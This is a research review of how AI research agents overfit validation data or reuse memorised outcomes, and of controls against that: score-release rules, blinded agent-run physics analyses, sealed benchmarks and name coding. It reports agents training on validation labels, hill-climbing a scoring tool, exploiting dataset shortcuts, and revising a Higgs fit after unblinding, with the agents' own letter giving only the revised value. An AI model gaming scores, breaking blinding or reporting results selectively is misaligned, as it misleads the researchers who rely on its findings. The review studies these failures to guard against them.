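Bertran and colleagues tested how much a research agent's success depends on details of the validation set, the holdout data it uses to compare models. They argue that overfitting on popular benchmarks is mild because successful strategies are simple. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but the winning strategy often consists of a few familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. A strategy that short cannot contain much information about individual validation cases.

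The experiment used three agents, all Claude Opus models running in Claude Code:

1. The explorer edited a training script, trained a model, received its validation score and tried again, for up to several hundred rounds. Each new best score counted as a checkpoint.
2. The compressor read the explorer's logs and its best script, and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
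3. The reproducer, a fresh agent, received this description and the training data. It had no access to the explorer's code or logs, or to the validation data, and its instructions forbade it to tune the model.

If the explorer's gains came from quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should lose them. The researchers ran the experiment on eight datasets. Five involved classifying incomes from census records, synthetic gene-expression profiles, the sentiment of sentences, and two sets of images. The other three involved generating images, modelling language, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The researchers measured how well the models really worked on a separate holdout set that none of the agents could use.

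The explorer's validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10, where the short description left out too much. One language-modelling strategy had about 30 non-default settings, yet the reproducer could still match it from a 16-token description and failed only at eight tokens. In tests on six datasets, a reproducer given an empty description did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions carried useful information.

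The 5% criterion is fairly generous and could miss moderate overfitting. If the explorer's accuracy was 94%, a reproducer could score four points lower and still pass. The close match between the explorer's own validation and holdout scores is stronger evidence against overfitting. The formal bound for the descriptions is also loose, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including meaningless ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 10,000 validation cases, it allows an error of about 0.14 for a 32-token message.

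In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues replaced the score with a one-bit version of the Ladder. After each submission, the explorer learned only whether the model had beaten the best one so far. It did as well as the explorer with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. The researchers allowed at most 50 queries and seven improvements, which kept the transcript short enough for a useful guarantee. On the five classification datasets, a sharper version of the transcript bound gave maximum errors of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and checkpoint. The observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0 to 1.9 points, all within the bounds.

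One-bit feedback may have hindered the explorer so little because it had plenty of labelled training data. It could set some aside and measure its own progress at full precision. An agent in CoDaS or AgentScore has no labels of its own, so the runner's replies are its only evidence about the outcome. One-bit replies would probably slow such an agent much more, but the experiment does not test this.

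### When the explorer can read the validation data

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They put the validation cases and labels in the explorer's workspace and told it to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The explorers had mostly trained on the validation set instead of using it as a test. On some tasks they fine-tuned a finished model on the validation cases, and on others they mixed those cases into the training data.

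The reproducers did not achieve these gains. With descriptions of up to 128 tokens, they fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38 overfitting checkpoints and at six of the other 64. Rerunning a strategy from a short description could therefore help check an agent suspected of exploiting its validation data, though it would occasionally raise a false alarm.

This is good evidence for keeping label rows away from agents, but it does not show how much the access alone contributed. The prompt changed at the same time, the validation set became smaller on five of the eight datasets (in one case from 5,000 images to 200), and two datasets had deliberately wrong labels added. Bertran and colleagues did not test the aggressive prompt on agents that saw only scores. Agents' behaviour depends heavily on how the task is worded, so the mild overfitting in the main experiment may not extend to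 an agent under pressure to win.

### Agents with a scoring tool

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what agents do with unlimited exact scores. The agents had four scientific tasks: estimating the redshift of galaxies, answering astronomy questions, finding promoter regions in DNA and predicting how RNA folds. In 4,800 runs, the agent also had a tool that scored its current answers against the correct ones, with no limit on its use. The agents used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B and Step-3.7-Flash.

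An agent could use this tool to check its method, or it could hill-climb, which means searching for answers that score well without improving the method. The researchers flagged a run as likely hill-climbing if the agent called the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeated calls came after it had edited files without rerunning any code. They flagged 210 runs, or 4.4%. The rate was 10 to 15% on the galaxy task, where one agent called the tool 111 times, and at most 1.5% on the astronomy questions. In most runs the agent rarely used the tool, but in 8 to 22% of runs, depending on the task and model, it called the tool at least five times.

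The low overall rate suggests that these agents don't usually exploit a score even when they can. But the flagging rule misses an agent that reruns its code with a hundred settings and keeps the best result, which is the more common way to overfit. The galaxy task has only 20 test images, so this search could easily produce a misleading score.

The tool raised the agents' results on every task. On the three tasks where a specialist model outperforms the language model alone, the tool raised the share of that gap the agent closed from 0.822 to 0.923 for Qwen and from 0.865 to 0.889 for Step. Leaving out the flagged runs barely changes Qwen's share but lowers Step's to 0.878, which removes almost half of its gain, although Wiedmann and colleagues report that the results barely change. The final scores also come from the same answers that the tool used, so the gains could come from better methods,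 overfitting or both. A second set of test cases would have settled this.

### Comparing ways to release a score

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several release rules under the same attack. In their setting, an agent earns a reward whenever its predictions improve on a hidden set of cases. An attacking program made 8,000 queries about 200 hidden cases to try to raise its reward without really improving. The researchers measured the difference between its apparent progress on the hidden cases and its progress on fresh ones. They measured progress in log-loss, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, which in this experiment could not exceed about 4.6 per prediction. They counted the attack as successful if the difference exceeded 1.64, a limit derived from the sampling error for 200 cases.

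When the runner returned every exact score, the average difference was 3.24 and the attack succeeded in all 20 repetitions. Scoring each query on a fresh subsample reduced the difference to 1.37, just under the limit. The subsamples presumably came from a pool that the runner reused, because entirely new cases for every query would have left the attacker almost nothing to exploit. The Ladder, rounded scores and a single release at the end each reduced the difference to zero.

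The table does not show how much an honest agent could still learn under each rule. A single release at the end stops the attack by giving the agent no feedback during its search, so a rule with a difference of zero may still be a poor choice. Using more cases also helped, even with the rule unchanged. With exact scores, the attack succeeded in every repetition with up to 800 cases and in none with 3,200 or more.

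In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested REUSE, a method that returns only the decision whether to adopt a proposed change. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types, and a runner decided whether to adopt one. REUSE counts the possible histories of decisions and makes the significance threshold stricter to cover them all. By round 50, after three adoptions, there are about 9.4 million possible histories, and the p-value threshold is about 10^−14. If the old and new programs disagree on 1,000 test cases, the new one must be right on roughly 620 of them to meet that threshold, compared with 527 for an ordinary test at the 0.05 level.

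The table compares REUSE with three simpler rules over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation cases. A false adoption is a change that did not improve results on 50,000 further cases. The last column shows how much the evaluation cases overstated the final program's gain.

| Rule for adopting a change | Adoptions per run | False adoptions, all runs | Real gain in accuracy (points) | Overstatement (points) |
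|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the round, if better at all | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Significant at 0.05, no correction | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Nearly a fifth of the changes adopted under the loosest rule were false, yet that rule produced a final program as good as any other. If only the finished program matters, a few useless changes do little harm. They matter more in science, because each adopted change may become a claim in a paper, for example, that a certain sleep measure predicts depression.

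REUSE's large lead over the Bonferroni rule is surprising because, if REUSE tests eight candidates in every round, its threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's from the first adoption onwards. The lead may come from an option Sun and colleagues describe, in which the proposer first uses separate development data to choose one candidate, leaving REUSE fewer tests to correct for. With 10,000 evaluation cases, the lead shrank to 0.29 points, with gains of 7.19 points for REUSE and 6.90 for Bonferroni. The proposer also received detailed feedback from 20,000 labelled development cases. As with Bertran and colleagues' explorer, restricting one source of feedback did little to reduce performance because the agent had another.

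### What rounding, query budgets and fresh data buy

Rounding the returned score is the easiest protection. With 10,000 cases and an accuracy of about 0.80, chance alone moves the holdout score by about 0.004, so the third and fourth decimals are mostly noise. Dropping them lowers the bound for 100 scores from 0.215 to 0.152. The agent loses little useful information unless it is comparing two very similar models, since the difference between their scores on the same cases can be more precise than either score. But two decimals still allow a lot of overfitting over many queries, and rounding to two decimals did little to protect individual scores in the wristband study. Returning only yes or no lowers the bound to 0.060, but an agent without labels of its own would then find it hard to tell a promising failure from a hopeless one.

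A query budget of ten four-digit scores instead of 100 reduces the bound from 0.215 to 0.069, a bigger improvement than dropping two digits from every score. But it also removes most of the agent's search, and the agent may use up queries on a poor early choice that it needed later. The budget has to cover every copy of the agent, every restart and every person who looks at the results and suggests what to try next. A system that works in rounds, such as CoDaS with its four rounds on the depression data, can set its budget by the number of results it returns in each round.

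Scores on fresh data don't depend on earlier answers, provided nobody has used the data before. Splitting an existing dataset into fresh batches has limited benefit because each batch is smaller. If the runner splits 10,000 cases into ten batches and uses each for one exact score, all ten scores are within 0.055 of the truth with 95% confidence. If it instead reuses all 10,000 cases for ten two-digit scores, the bound for the final model is 0.050. Collecting data from new participants avoids this trade-off, but recruiting them can take months and cost far more than running the agent. The new data also don't expose leaks such as length of stay in LeakBench.

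A simpler arrangement is to let the agent search freely on half of the cases and keep the other half for a single final test. With 5,000 cases in the final half, the score is within 0.019 of its true value with 95% confidence, no matter how many queries the agent made during the search or how exact the replies were. The agent has less data for its search, and if the finding fails the final test, the agent can't revise it and test it again on the same cases.

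## Fixing the analysis before the real data are opened

Keeping half the cases for a final test works only if the agent stops changing its analysis before the test. Particle physicists follow this rule strictly. They build and check nearly the whole analysis on simulated collisions and on parts of the real data that don't reveal the result, and only then look at the events that do. In 2026, several groups had agents work this way.

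### A blinded analysis run by agents

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, Just Furnish Context (JFC), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, first posted in March. A physicist gives JFC the location of the data and a short prompt, such as a request to measure how often the Higgs boson decays in a certain way. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then plan the measurement, write the code, estimate the uncertainties and draft the paper. An orchestrator agent assigns the work, and reviewer agents check each phase before the next starts.

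JFC blinds the signal region, the part of the data where the effect under study would appear. Every agent works under a standing instruction to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." The analysis goes through these steps:

1. The agents define the signal region, decide which events to keep and list the sources of uncertainty, using two or three published analyses as references.
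2. They examine the data files, write the event selection and test their background estimates in control regions, which are parts of the real data that should contain little signal.
3. They fit Asimov data, an artificial dataset in which every count equals its expected value. They also inject a fake signal of known size to see whether the fit recovers it.
4. They run the full analysis on a random 10% of the signal region and compare the result with the expected one.
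5. The system stops and gives a physicist a summary of the draft paper, the 10% results and a seven-point checklist. The physicist approves the unblinding, requests changes or halts the analysis.
6. After approval, the agents analyse all the data and compare the result with those from the Asimov data and the 10% sample.

The checklist requires the background model to pass its tests in every validation region. The fit must be stable with all uncertainties included and must recover the injected signals. The expected results must make physical sense, and the 10% sample must show nothing unexpected. The reviewer agents must have approved the work, and the draft must be ready to publish except for the full result. A physicist can judge most of these points without real signal-region data, and can therefore object to a method before knowing which way the objection would move the final number.

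### What enforces the rule

The blinding rule appears to be enforced only by instructions. The agents know where the data are from the start, and Moreno and colleagues describe no file permission or separate process that would keep them out of the signal region. The stop before unblinding is probably no better enforced, because the orchestrator is also a language model and the toolkit is described as mostly structured prompts. Moreno and colleagues also report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. In their example, agents kept setting font sizes that the instructions forbade. That did no harm, but an agent that forgot the blinding rule in the same way would see the result.

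JFC reduces this risk by starting every subagent afresh with only the files and instructions for its task. Newer models may also follow such rules better, as the September runs of LeakBench suggest. But CoDaS's runners offer stronger protection in principle, since an agent that has no access to the labels cannot read them by mistake. JFC could do something similar. Once the agents have defined the signal region, a fixed program could move the events in that region to a directory the agents cannot open, release a tenth for the trial run, and release the rest when the physicist approves.

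*Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a case study from November, also relies on instruction. Its agent reproduced a published quantity using 200,000 simulated events and was told not to use the published values as a target. The formal comparison with those values came only after the agent's analysis was final. The agent ran into software faults and a mismatch in how a simulation program treats the muon's mass, and it diagnosed them directly instead of adjusting the analysis until the result matched the published values.

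### What the agents achieved

Moreno and colleagues report six JFC analyses, five using archived data from the ALEPH experiment and one using open data from the CMS experiment, both at CERN. Each took roughly ten hours. Nine of the measured quantities had a published reference value, and eight agreed with it to within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard deviations too low because the agents had not fully corrected for the effect of collision energy on their event selection. Some of the agreement also reflects large uncertainties. For example, the agents' value for the strength of the strong nuclear force was almost 10% too low but had an uncertainty of about 17%.

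The Higgs measurement shows how blinding can fail after the data are open. It measures the signal strength, which is the observed rate of Higgs decays to two tau particles divided by the rate the Standard Model predicts. The first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. The agent then found that the fit used an arbitrary 35% uncertainty for one background, top-quark pairs, although the agent had already measured that background in a control region. It put the measurement into the fit, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13, close to the published 1.01 ± 0.41.

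The correction is defensible, and the second fit is probably better. But the first result was only about half a standard deviation below the predicted value of 1, so that value was no reason to suspect a fault. If the first fit had returned 1.1, the agent might never have looked for a fault. Under the strict rule that physicists follow, the collaboration would have agreed to accept the first result. Under MacCoun's looser version, it could publish the second if it marked the change as post-blind. Moreno and colleagues disclose both values, but the journal-style letter that the agents wrote gives only 1.20. The reviewer agents could have caught the problem before unblinding, since the control-region measurement already existed.

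The agents' other showcase result followed the rule more closely. It maps how quarks from Z decays radiate further particles, which nobody had measured before in electron-positron collisions. According to the agents' letter, the corrections and the estimates of systematic uncertainty did not change after unblinding. Because there was no earlier measurement, the agents had less to be biased towards, but physicists also have nothing to check the result against. Moreno and colleagues therefore present it as a candidate for others to verify.

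### Rerunning a frozen method on many hidden truths

Blinding the data hides little when the agent can look up the published answer, as it could for most of the JFC measurements. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark whose team includes all six JFC authors, avoids this problem by changing the answer so that it no longer matches the published one.

An agent gets one session of at most 7.5 hours, with web access, to write an analysis pipeline. It can freely explore a public dataset built from simulated CMS collisions. The organisers then freeze the pipeline and run it offline on sealed datasets the agent has never seen. Each sealed dataset has its own true values for quantities such as the Higgs mass, and most also have an altered detector response.

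For each sealed dataset, Novák and colleagues compute a penalty:

Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + ½(z² − 1)

Here σ is the pipeline's stated uncertainty, σ_ref is the uncertainty of an expert analysis of the same dataset, and z is the pipeline's error divided by σ. The first term penalises imprecision, and the second penalises errors that are large compared with σ. An unbiased pipeline that matches the expert's precision and states its uncertainty correctly has an average penalty of zero, because its z² averages 1.

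Suppose a pipeline ignores the data and always reports the known real Higgs mass, 125 GeV, with the expert's uncertainty of 0.2 GeV. If the true mass in the dataset is 125 GeV, z is 0 and the penalty is −0.5, which is better than an honest analysis gets on average. If the true mass is 115 GeV, z is 50 and the penalty is about 1,250.

Testing on datasets with different true masses also exposes milder tuning. Suppose an agent has adjusted a fit on the public dataset until the fit pulls every mass 5% of the way towards 125 GeV. The fit makes no systematic error when the true mass is 125 GeV, so no single dataset at that mass could reveal the fault, however large it was. When the true mass is 115 GeV, the fit gives 115.5 GeV on average, an error of 2.5 times its uncertainty, which adds about 3.1 to the penalty.

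Using many datasets also reduces the role of luck. In a simplified simulation of seven flawed strategies, Novák and colleagues found that a flawed strategy could beat the expert analysis in up to 35% of trials with one sealed dataset. With ten datasets the figure was about 3% or less, and with twenty it was below 0.5%. They also submitted deliberately flawed pipelines to the real Higgs-mass task. A pipeline that reported a memorised value got less than 1% of the expert's score, and one that skipped the detector calibration got 4%.

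The final score adds smaller penalties for faults such as a poorly fitting model to the average penalty, then converts the total into a percentage of the expert's score. A score of 50% roughly means that the pipeline did as well as the expert analysis would with half the data. Eleven models each had nine sessions on every task.

| Task | What the pipeline must determine | Best session |
|---|---|---|
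| HiggsLepMass | The Higgs boson's mass and production rate | Claude Opus 5.5, 89% |
| HiggsWidth | The Higgs boson's width and production rate | GPT 6.1 Sol, below 100% |
| LepCalib | Corrections to measurements of electrons and muons | Gemini 4 Argon, below 100% |
| JetCalib | Corrections to the measured energy of particle jets | Gemini 4 Argon, above 100% |

Averaged over all sessions and tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 60%, GPT 6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. Results varied widely between sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% on the Higgs-mass task, but three of its sessions with the same prompt and settings ranged from 8% to 89%. The leading models scored no higher with an expert's step-by-step plan than with a prompt that gave only some physics background.

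The pipelines understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them, which is hard to detect when the true answer is unknown. The six sessions that beat the expert on JetCalib produced corrections about as accurate as the expert's, but their stated uncertainties were about half as large. The expert's uncertainties cover possible flaws in the simulation, which the sealed datasets do not vary, so the same pipelines could be overconfident on real collisions.

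HEP-Ex-Bench enforces its freeze technically, because the agent has no access to the sealed data while it works and is no longer present when the pipeline runs. The approach needs a realistic simulator, which most fields lack. In the wristband study, researchers could partly make up for the lack of a simulator by keeping the real feature table and generating sets of artificial depression scores, each with a different known relationship to the features.

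### What planning without the data costs

*Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) gives some idea of what an agent loses when it has to settle its design early. The researchers gave agents 24 public machine-health datasets, covering equipment such as bearings, batteries and engines. The agents had two hours to build a program that predicts, for example, how long a machine will keep working. The researchers then tested the program on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. The score is the percentage of a simple baseline's error that the program removes, so a score of 50 means it removes half the error.

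Chen and colleagues also asked two agents, GPT-6 Astra and the weaker GPT-6 Luna, to write plans without seeing any data values. The planners received the task description, the machine's documentation and a list of the files, fields and sampling rates. Each agent then carried out the plans with full access to the development data. The table compares these results with those from plans based on designs that an agent had developed on the data.

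| Who designed the method | Saw the data first | Score when Luna carried it out | Score when Astra carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Yes | 36.8 | 44.2 (own run, no written plan) |
| Luna | Yes | 31.0 (own run, no written plan) | 31.5 |
| Astra | No | 27.6 | 29.5 |
| Luna | No | 26.0 | 28.0 |

Astra scored 14.7 points lower when it planned without the data, and Luna scored 5.0 points lower. The two agents' plans were nearly equally good when neither had seen any values, so most of Astra's advantage came from what it learned by trying things on the data. One of its designs predicts the wear of a milling cutter from accumulated vibration, after raising the vibration to a power between 2 and 3. Astra chose the powers by comparing predictions with measured wear, which an agent without the labels could not have done.

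The loss was larger on less familiar datasets. Plans written without data scored 8 to 12 points below Astra's own designs on the 16 best-known datasets, and 27 to 30 points below on the eight less-known ones. New research resembles the less-known datasets more closely, so the larger loss may be the better estimate for it.

Part of that larger loss, however, came from removing shortcuts that had no scientific value. In one dataset, the experimenters had introduced faults into every air-handling unit on the same schedule, so the time alone revealed the fault. Most of the leading agents found and used this pattern. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 fell to about 18 or less. Without this dataset and two others with similar shortcuts, the gap on the less-known datasets shrinks to 15 to 23 points.

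These figures do not measure the cost of hiding labels alone, because the planners saw neither the labels nor the sensor readings. They also had no tools, so they couldn't test an idea even on made-up data. A direct comparison would give the same agent the same tools and time under four conditions:

- **Description only:** the task description and the layout of the files.
- **Features:** all the sensor readings, but no labels.
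- **Features and runner:** the readings, plus summary statistics from a runner that holds the labels.
- **Full access:** the readings and the labels.

A fresh agent would then carry out each plan, and the researchers would score the results on hidden machines. The gap between the features condition and full access would measure how much hiding the labels lowers the score, and the runner condition would show how much of that loss summary statistics recover. Each condition would need several runs, because Chen and colleagues saw an agent's score on one dataset change by over 30 points between repeat runs. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with shuffled labels and count the false findings, because hiding the labels is meant to prevent them.

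### How much to open before the freeze

The main objection to freezing the analysis early is that real data contain surprises that no plan anticipates. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), agents analysed ALEPH data while a physicist approved each stage. The physicist inspected the distribution of events by angle, noticed an excess in one direction, and traced it to a region of the detector. An analysis designed only on simulation could have missed the excess.

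This example supports opening the features more than it supports opening the outcome. The analysis measured thrust, which is how strongly the particles in a collision line up along one axis, and the excess appeared in the direction of that axis. The physicist could have found the excess with the thrust values hidden. Rubin's method for existing records also leaves the background variables open and hides the outcomes. Choices like the powers in Astra's wear model are harder to make with the outcome hidden, because they depend on how the features relate to it.

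Physicists can often make such choices on simulated data, so they lose relatively little by freezing the analysis. Biomarker researchers have no comparable simulator and may have to open some real outcomes. JFC's 10% sample is a compromise, and its usefulness depends on the size of the dataset. An estimate from a tenth of the data has about 3.2 times the statistical uncertainty of one from the full dataset, so the sample can expose a broken fit while revealing little about the final answer. But it can also be too small to help. The Higgs event category with the best signal-to-background ratio contained 71 events, so a 10% sample would include about seven.

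In the CoDaS depression data, a tenth would be about 750 people, enough for a correlation of 0.25 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. In the wristband study, a tenth would be ten people, and a correlation in a group that small has to exceed 0.63 to be significant. With so few volunteers, researchers would have to open a much larger share or rely on an earlier study to choose their features.

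An agent can also overfit the open part of the data. In JFC, a physicist who requests changes sends the agents back to the same 10% sample, and the final fit includes that sample. Suppose an agent tried 20 versions of an analysis on the open 10% and kept the one with the highest estimate. If the versions had independent errors, the estimate from the full data would be too high by about 0.6 of its statistical uncertainty, even though the agent didn't use the other 90% to choose the version. Versions of one analysis usually share most of their errors, so the real bias would be smaller. Leaving the open 10% out of the final result removes this bias and increases the statistical uncertainty by about 5%.

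## When the model already knows the outcomes

Sealing the outcome file does not help if the model learned the outcomes in training. Many scientific datasets have been public for years, and published papers report which of their variables predict the outcome. An agent that cannot open the file may still pick the right features from memory. This could partly explain why plans written without data worked better on well-known machine-health datasets than on obscure ones.

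### Recall and domain knowledge

A model's prior knowledge makes a proposal target-informed when it comes from the cases under analysis rather than from other cases. Suppose the agent in the wristband study proposes bedtime variation because earlier studies of other people linked irregular sleep to depression. The 100 volunteers' scores had no influence on that choice, so the p-value of 0.036 keeps its usual meaning. But if the model's training data included a paper that reported bedtime variation as the strongest of 200 correlations in these same 100 volunteers, the proposal is as target-informed as if the agent had read the score file.

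In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model's answer comes from general knowledge or from memorized outcomes, because the answer doesn't show its source. Sometimes the two overlap. For example, the general knowledge that women on the Titanic were more likely to survive comes from the fates of the same passengers who make up the popular Titanic dataset.

Chemistry offers a partial test of whether a model is recalling outcomes. A chemist can roughly estimate a molecule's solubility without having seen the dataset, but the third digit of a measured value is mostly measurement noise, which chemical knowledge can't predict. In *Molecular Déjà Vu*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 22 models for published values. They counted how many of the answers with the right first digit also had the right second digit, and then how many of those had the right third. Without recall, only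 about one in ten should pass each step. The test flagged 89 of 264 combinations of model and dataset, and 47 when the models were set to reason as little as possible. On FreeSolv, one model's median error was 0.020 kcal/mol, although most of the measurements have an assumed uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol.

The digit test misses approximate recall. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could reproduce 37% of the values in a solubility dataset to three digits. On lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for fatty solvents over water, no model matched digits more often than chance. The models still made useful predictions, so they seem to have learned about the property without memorizing the values. But a prediction based on a partly memorized value looks the same as a good chemical estimate, and the researchers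 acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two.

Ordinary tables have the same problem. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised many popular ones. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid some of the values in real rows and asked models to pick the true ones from five options. They found signs of prior exposure in four of eight public datasets, including the Titanic dataset, and the signs were generally stronger in larger models. Their test can detect prior exposure to a dataset but can't rule it out.

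### Replacing names with codes

If names trigger the memory, a researcher can remove the names. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) makes this a routine check. A program replaces each gene, drug or company name with a code such as "Gene_088", using the same code in every table, and shuffles the rows. The researcher also looks for numbers that reveal an identity, and rescales, groups or drops them. The model then does the task in separate sessions, once with codes and once with names, and the researcher compares the answers.

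Cuccarese applied the check to drug targets, the genes whose products a drug might act on. For each of four cancers, Claude received seven numerical features for 100 candidate genes and was told to rank the best 20 from those features alone. Replacing the names with codes changed an average of 16% of the top 20, or about three genes. Claude recovered all 11 approved targets among the candidates both with the names and with the codes.

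The named version favoured well-known genes. In colorectal cancer, it ranked KRAS first, citing "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the data, while the coded version ranked KRAS fifth. In glioblastoma, a brain cancer, the little-known gene DPP8 had the strongest feature values but fell from third to ninth when its name was visible.

Whether the KRAS remark counts as domain knowledge depends on the question. The existence of working drugs is relevant to a company choosing its next project, but it reveals the answer in a test of whether an agent can find approved targets from genetic data.

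The 16% is a rough figure because Cuccarese ran each version only once per cancer, and two runs with the same names would probably also have differed somewhat. Both versions found every approved target, but this is weak evidence that coding does no harm, since neither could have found more. Two of the cancers had only one approved target each. KRAS may not have been well hidden, since Cuccarese notes that its 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify it.

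### An audit of drug-development predictions

In a larger audit, *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) tested how much of an agent's score depends on the evidence it receives. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict, for each of 286 pairs of a drug target and a disease, whether any drug programme had advanced beyond Phase II, the middle stage of clinical trials. The agent normally received a dossier of mostly genetic evidence, without the outcome. They scored it on accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions.

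| What the agent received | Accuracy, all 286 pairs | Accuracy, rerun on 150 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Names and dossier | 0.783 | 0.760 |
| Dossier with the names coded | 0.531 | 0.560 |
| Names without the dossier | 0.836 | 0.807 |

About 52% of the 286 pairs had advanced, so always answering "yes" would score 0.521. The agent did little better than that when the names were coded. When the names were visible, it did slightly better without the dossier than with it. The rerun used fresh agents, and its complete logs showed no web searches, so the agents did not look up the answers.

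The score of 0.783 is therefore a very poor measure of how well the agent reasons from genetic evidence. The dossier contained very little good evidence (a simple statistical model trained on the genetic features scored 0.495), so the result doesn't show that the agent ignores good evidence. When Brilli and Georgila added a line to the prompt that gave the right answer 95% of the time, the agent followed it and scored 0.962. They also warn against concluding that the dossier did harm, since removing it made the prompt shorter and changed its format.

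The names could have helped through biological knowledge or through memory of the trial record. To distinguish these, Brilli and Georgila asked the model what it remembered about each pair's record, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. It gave usable answers for 238 pairs, and 83.6% of them were right. Its predictions for the same pairs, made without evidence, were right 84.9% of the time and agreed with its recalled answers in 93.7% of cases. The model's recalled counts of drug programmes for each pair also correlated with the real counts at 0.65. Biology does not determine that number, and the correlation held among targets of similar prominence.

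This is good evidence that the model has access to the outcomes, but weaker evidence that it used them. Brilli and Georgila found no significant link between whether the model recognised a pair and what it predicted for that pair. Replacing the names with codes also stopped the model from using anything it had learned about the biology of the target and the disease, so the 25-point drop is only an upper limit on how much recall contributed.

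Names matter less when the evidence is decisive. The audit included 96 questions about biology papers, each with a passage that contained the answer. With the full passage, the agent scored 99.0% with either real names or codes. With only the names left in the passage, it scored 53.1% with real names and 39.6% with codes. An isolated agent that receives only a few coarse statistics is closer to the second case, so it may rely more on memory.

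### Changing the true answer

Another way to detect recall is to change the true answer, as HEP-Ex-Bench does with the Higgs mass. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) does this with a famous study by the economist Robert LaLonde. In a randomised experiment, a job-training programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by an average of $1,794. Methodologists often replace the experiment's control group with people from ordinary surveys and test whether a statistical method can still recover that figure. This is difficult because the survey groups earned far more to begin with. Simply comparing participants with one of these groups suggests that training cut earnings by $15,205.

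Because $1,794 appears throughout the literature, an agent could repeat it from memory. Chou and colleagues resampled the rows, renamed the columns and added a known amount to the earnings of everyone who had received the training. The added amounts raised or lowered the true effect by up to twice its original size. The slope of the estimate against the added amount would be 0 if a model always repeated the published $1,794, and 1 if its estimate followed the data completely.

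When the prompt contained the full dataset, the agent's estimate rose by about $0.80 for each $1 increase in the true effect, a slope of about 0.8. Its answers were almost never close to $1,794, and it was clearly responding to the data. A slope below 1 might mean that a remembered value still had some influence, but poor estimation could also produce it.

A method can pass this test and still give a wrong estimate. Adding $1,000 to every trained person's earnings raises the plain comparison by exactly $1,000, so that method has a perfect slope of 1 even though its estimate is wrong by $17,000. In a separate comparison on the disguised data, only the full workflow, which runs fixed statistical code, was reasonably accurate, with median errors of 19% and 52% for the two survey groups. Chou and colleagues conclude that the disguise prevents recitation, but they report no runs on the undisguised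 data, where the agent might not have recited the figure either.

A quicker check is to ask the agent for a result without giving it the data. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave its agent only a paper's reference and main claim and asked for the size of the effect. If the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one, the researchers flagged the study as possibly contaminated. The main results changed little. A guess can also come that close by chance, especially when effects are small, so a flag is a reason to look further but doesn't prove that the agent recalled the result.

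### How much a disguise hides

A capable model can sometimes work out what disguised data represents. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to forecast 324 Japanese horse races from 2024. The standard version replaces the names of horses and jockeys with codes and calendar dates with day numbers. A stricter version also hides the names of the data fields, codes the categories and rescales the numbers. Strong models still identified some of the fields from the structure of the values.

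The stricter disguise reduced the typical probability that an agent gave to the winning horse by only about 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 6% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 13% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model. The strong models may have been affected less because they undid part of the disguise, or because they are better at finding patterns in unlabelled numbers.

The races also remain identifiable in principle. The visible details distinguished 350 of the 360 races that Xie and colleagues checked from others at the same racecourse on the same day. They searched 431 runs for signs that an agent had identified a date or remembered a result, and found none. In those runs, the forecasts came from a program that the agent had written beforehand, so any remembered result would have had to appear in its code. An agent that forecasts each race directly could use a remembered result without leaving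 that evidence.

Partial disguises fail in chemistry as well. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) tried several on boiling points that the models had clearly memorised. Hiding the property's name did nothing to prevent recall, and rescaling the values prevented it only in the weaker models. Recall fell to chance level only when the researchers also rewrote the notation for the molecules' structure. The later *Molecular Déjà Vu* used rewritten notation on newer models and still flagged 3 of the 12 combinations it tested. Replacing a name with a description can be even worse. When Brilli and Georgila described genes by their function, a model recovered the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 prompts that used codes.

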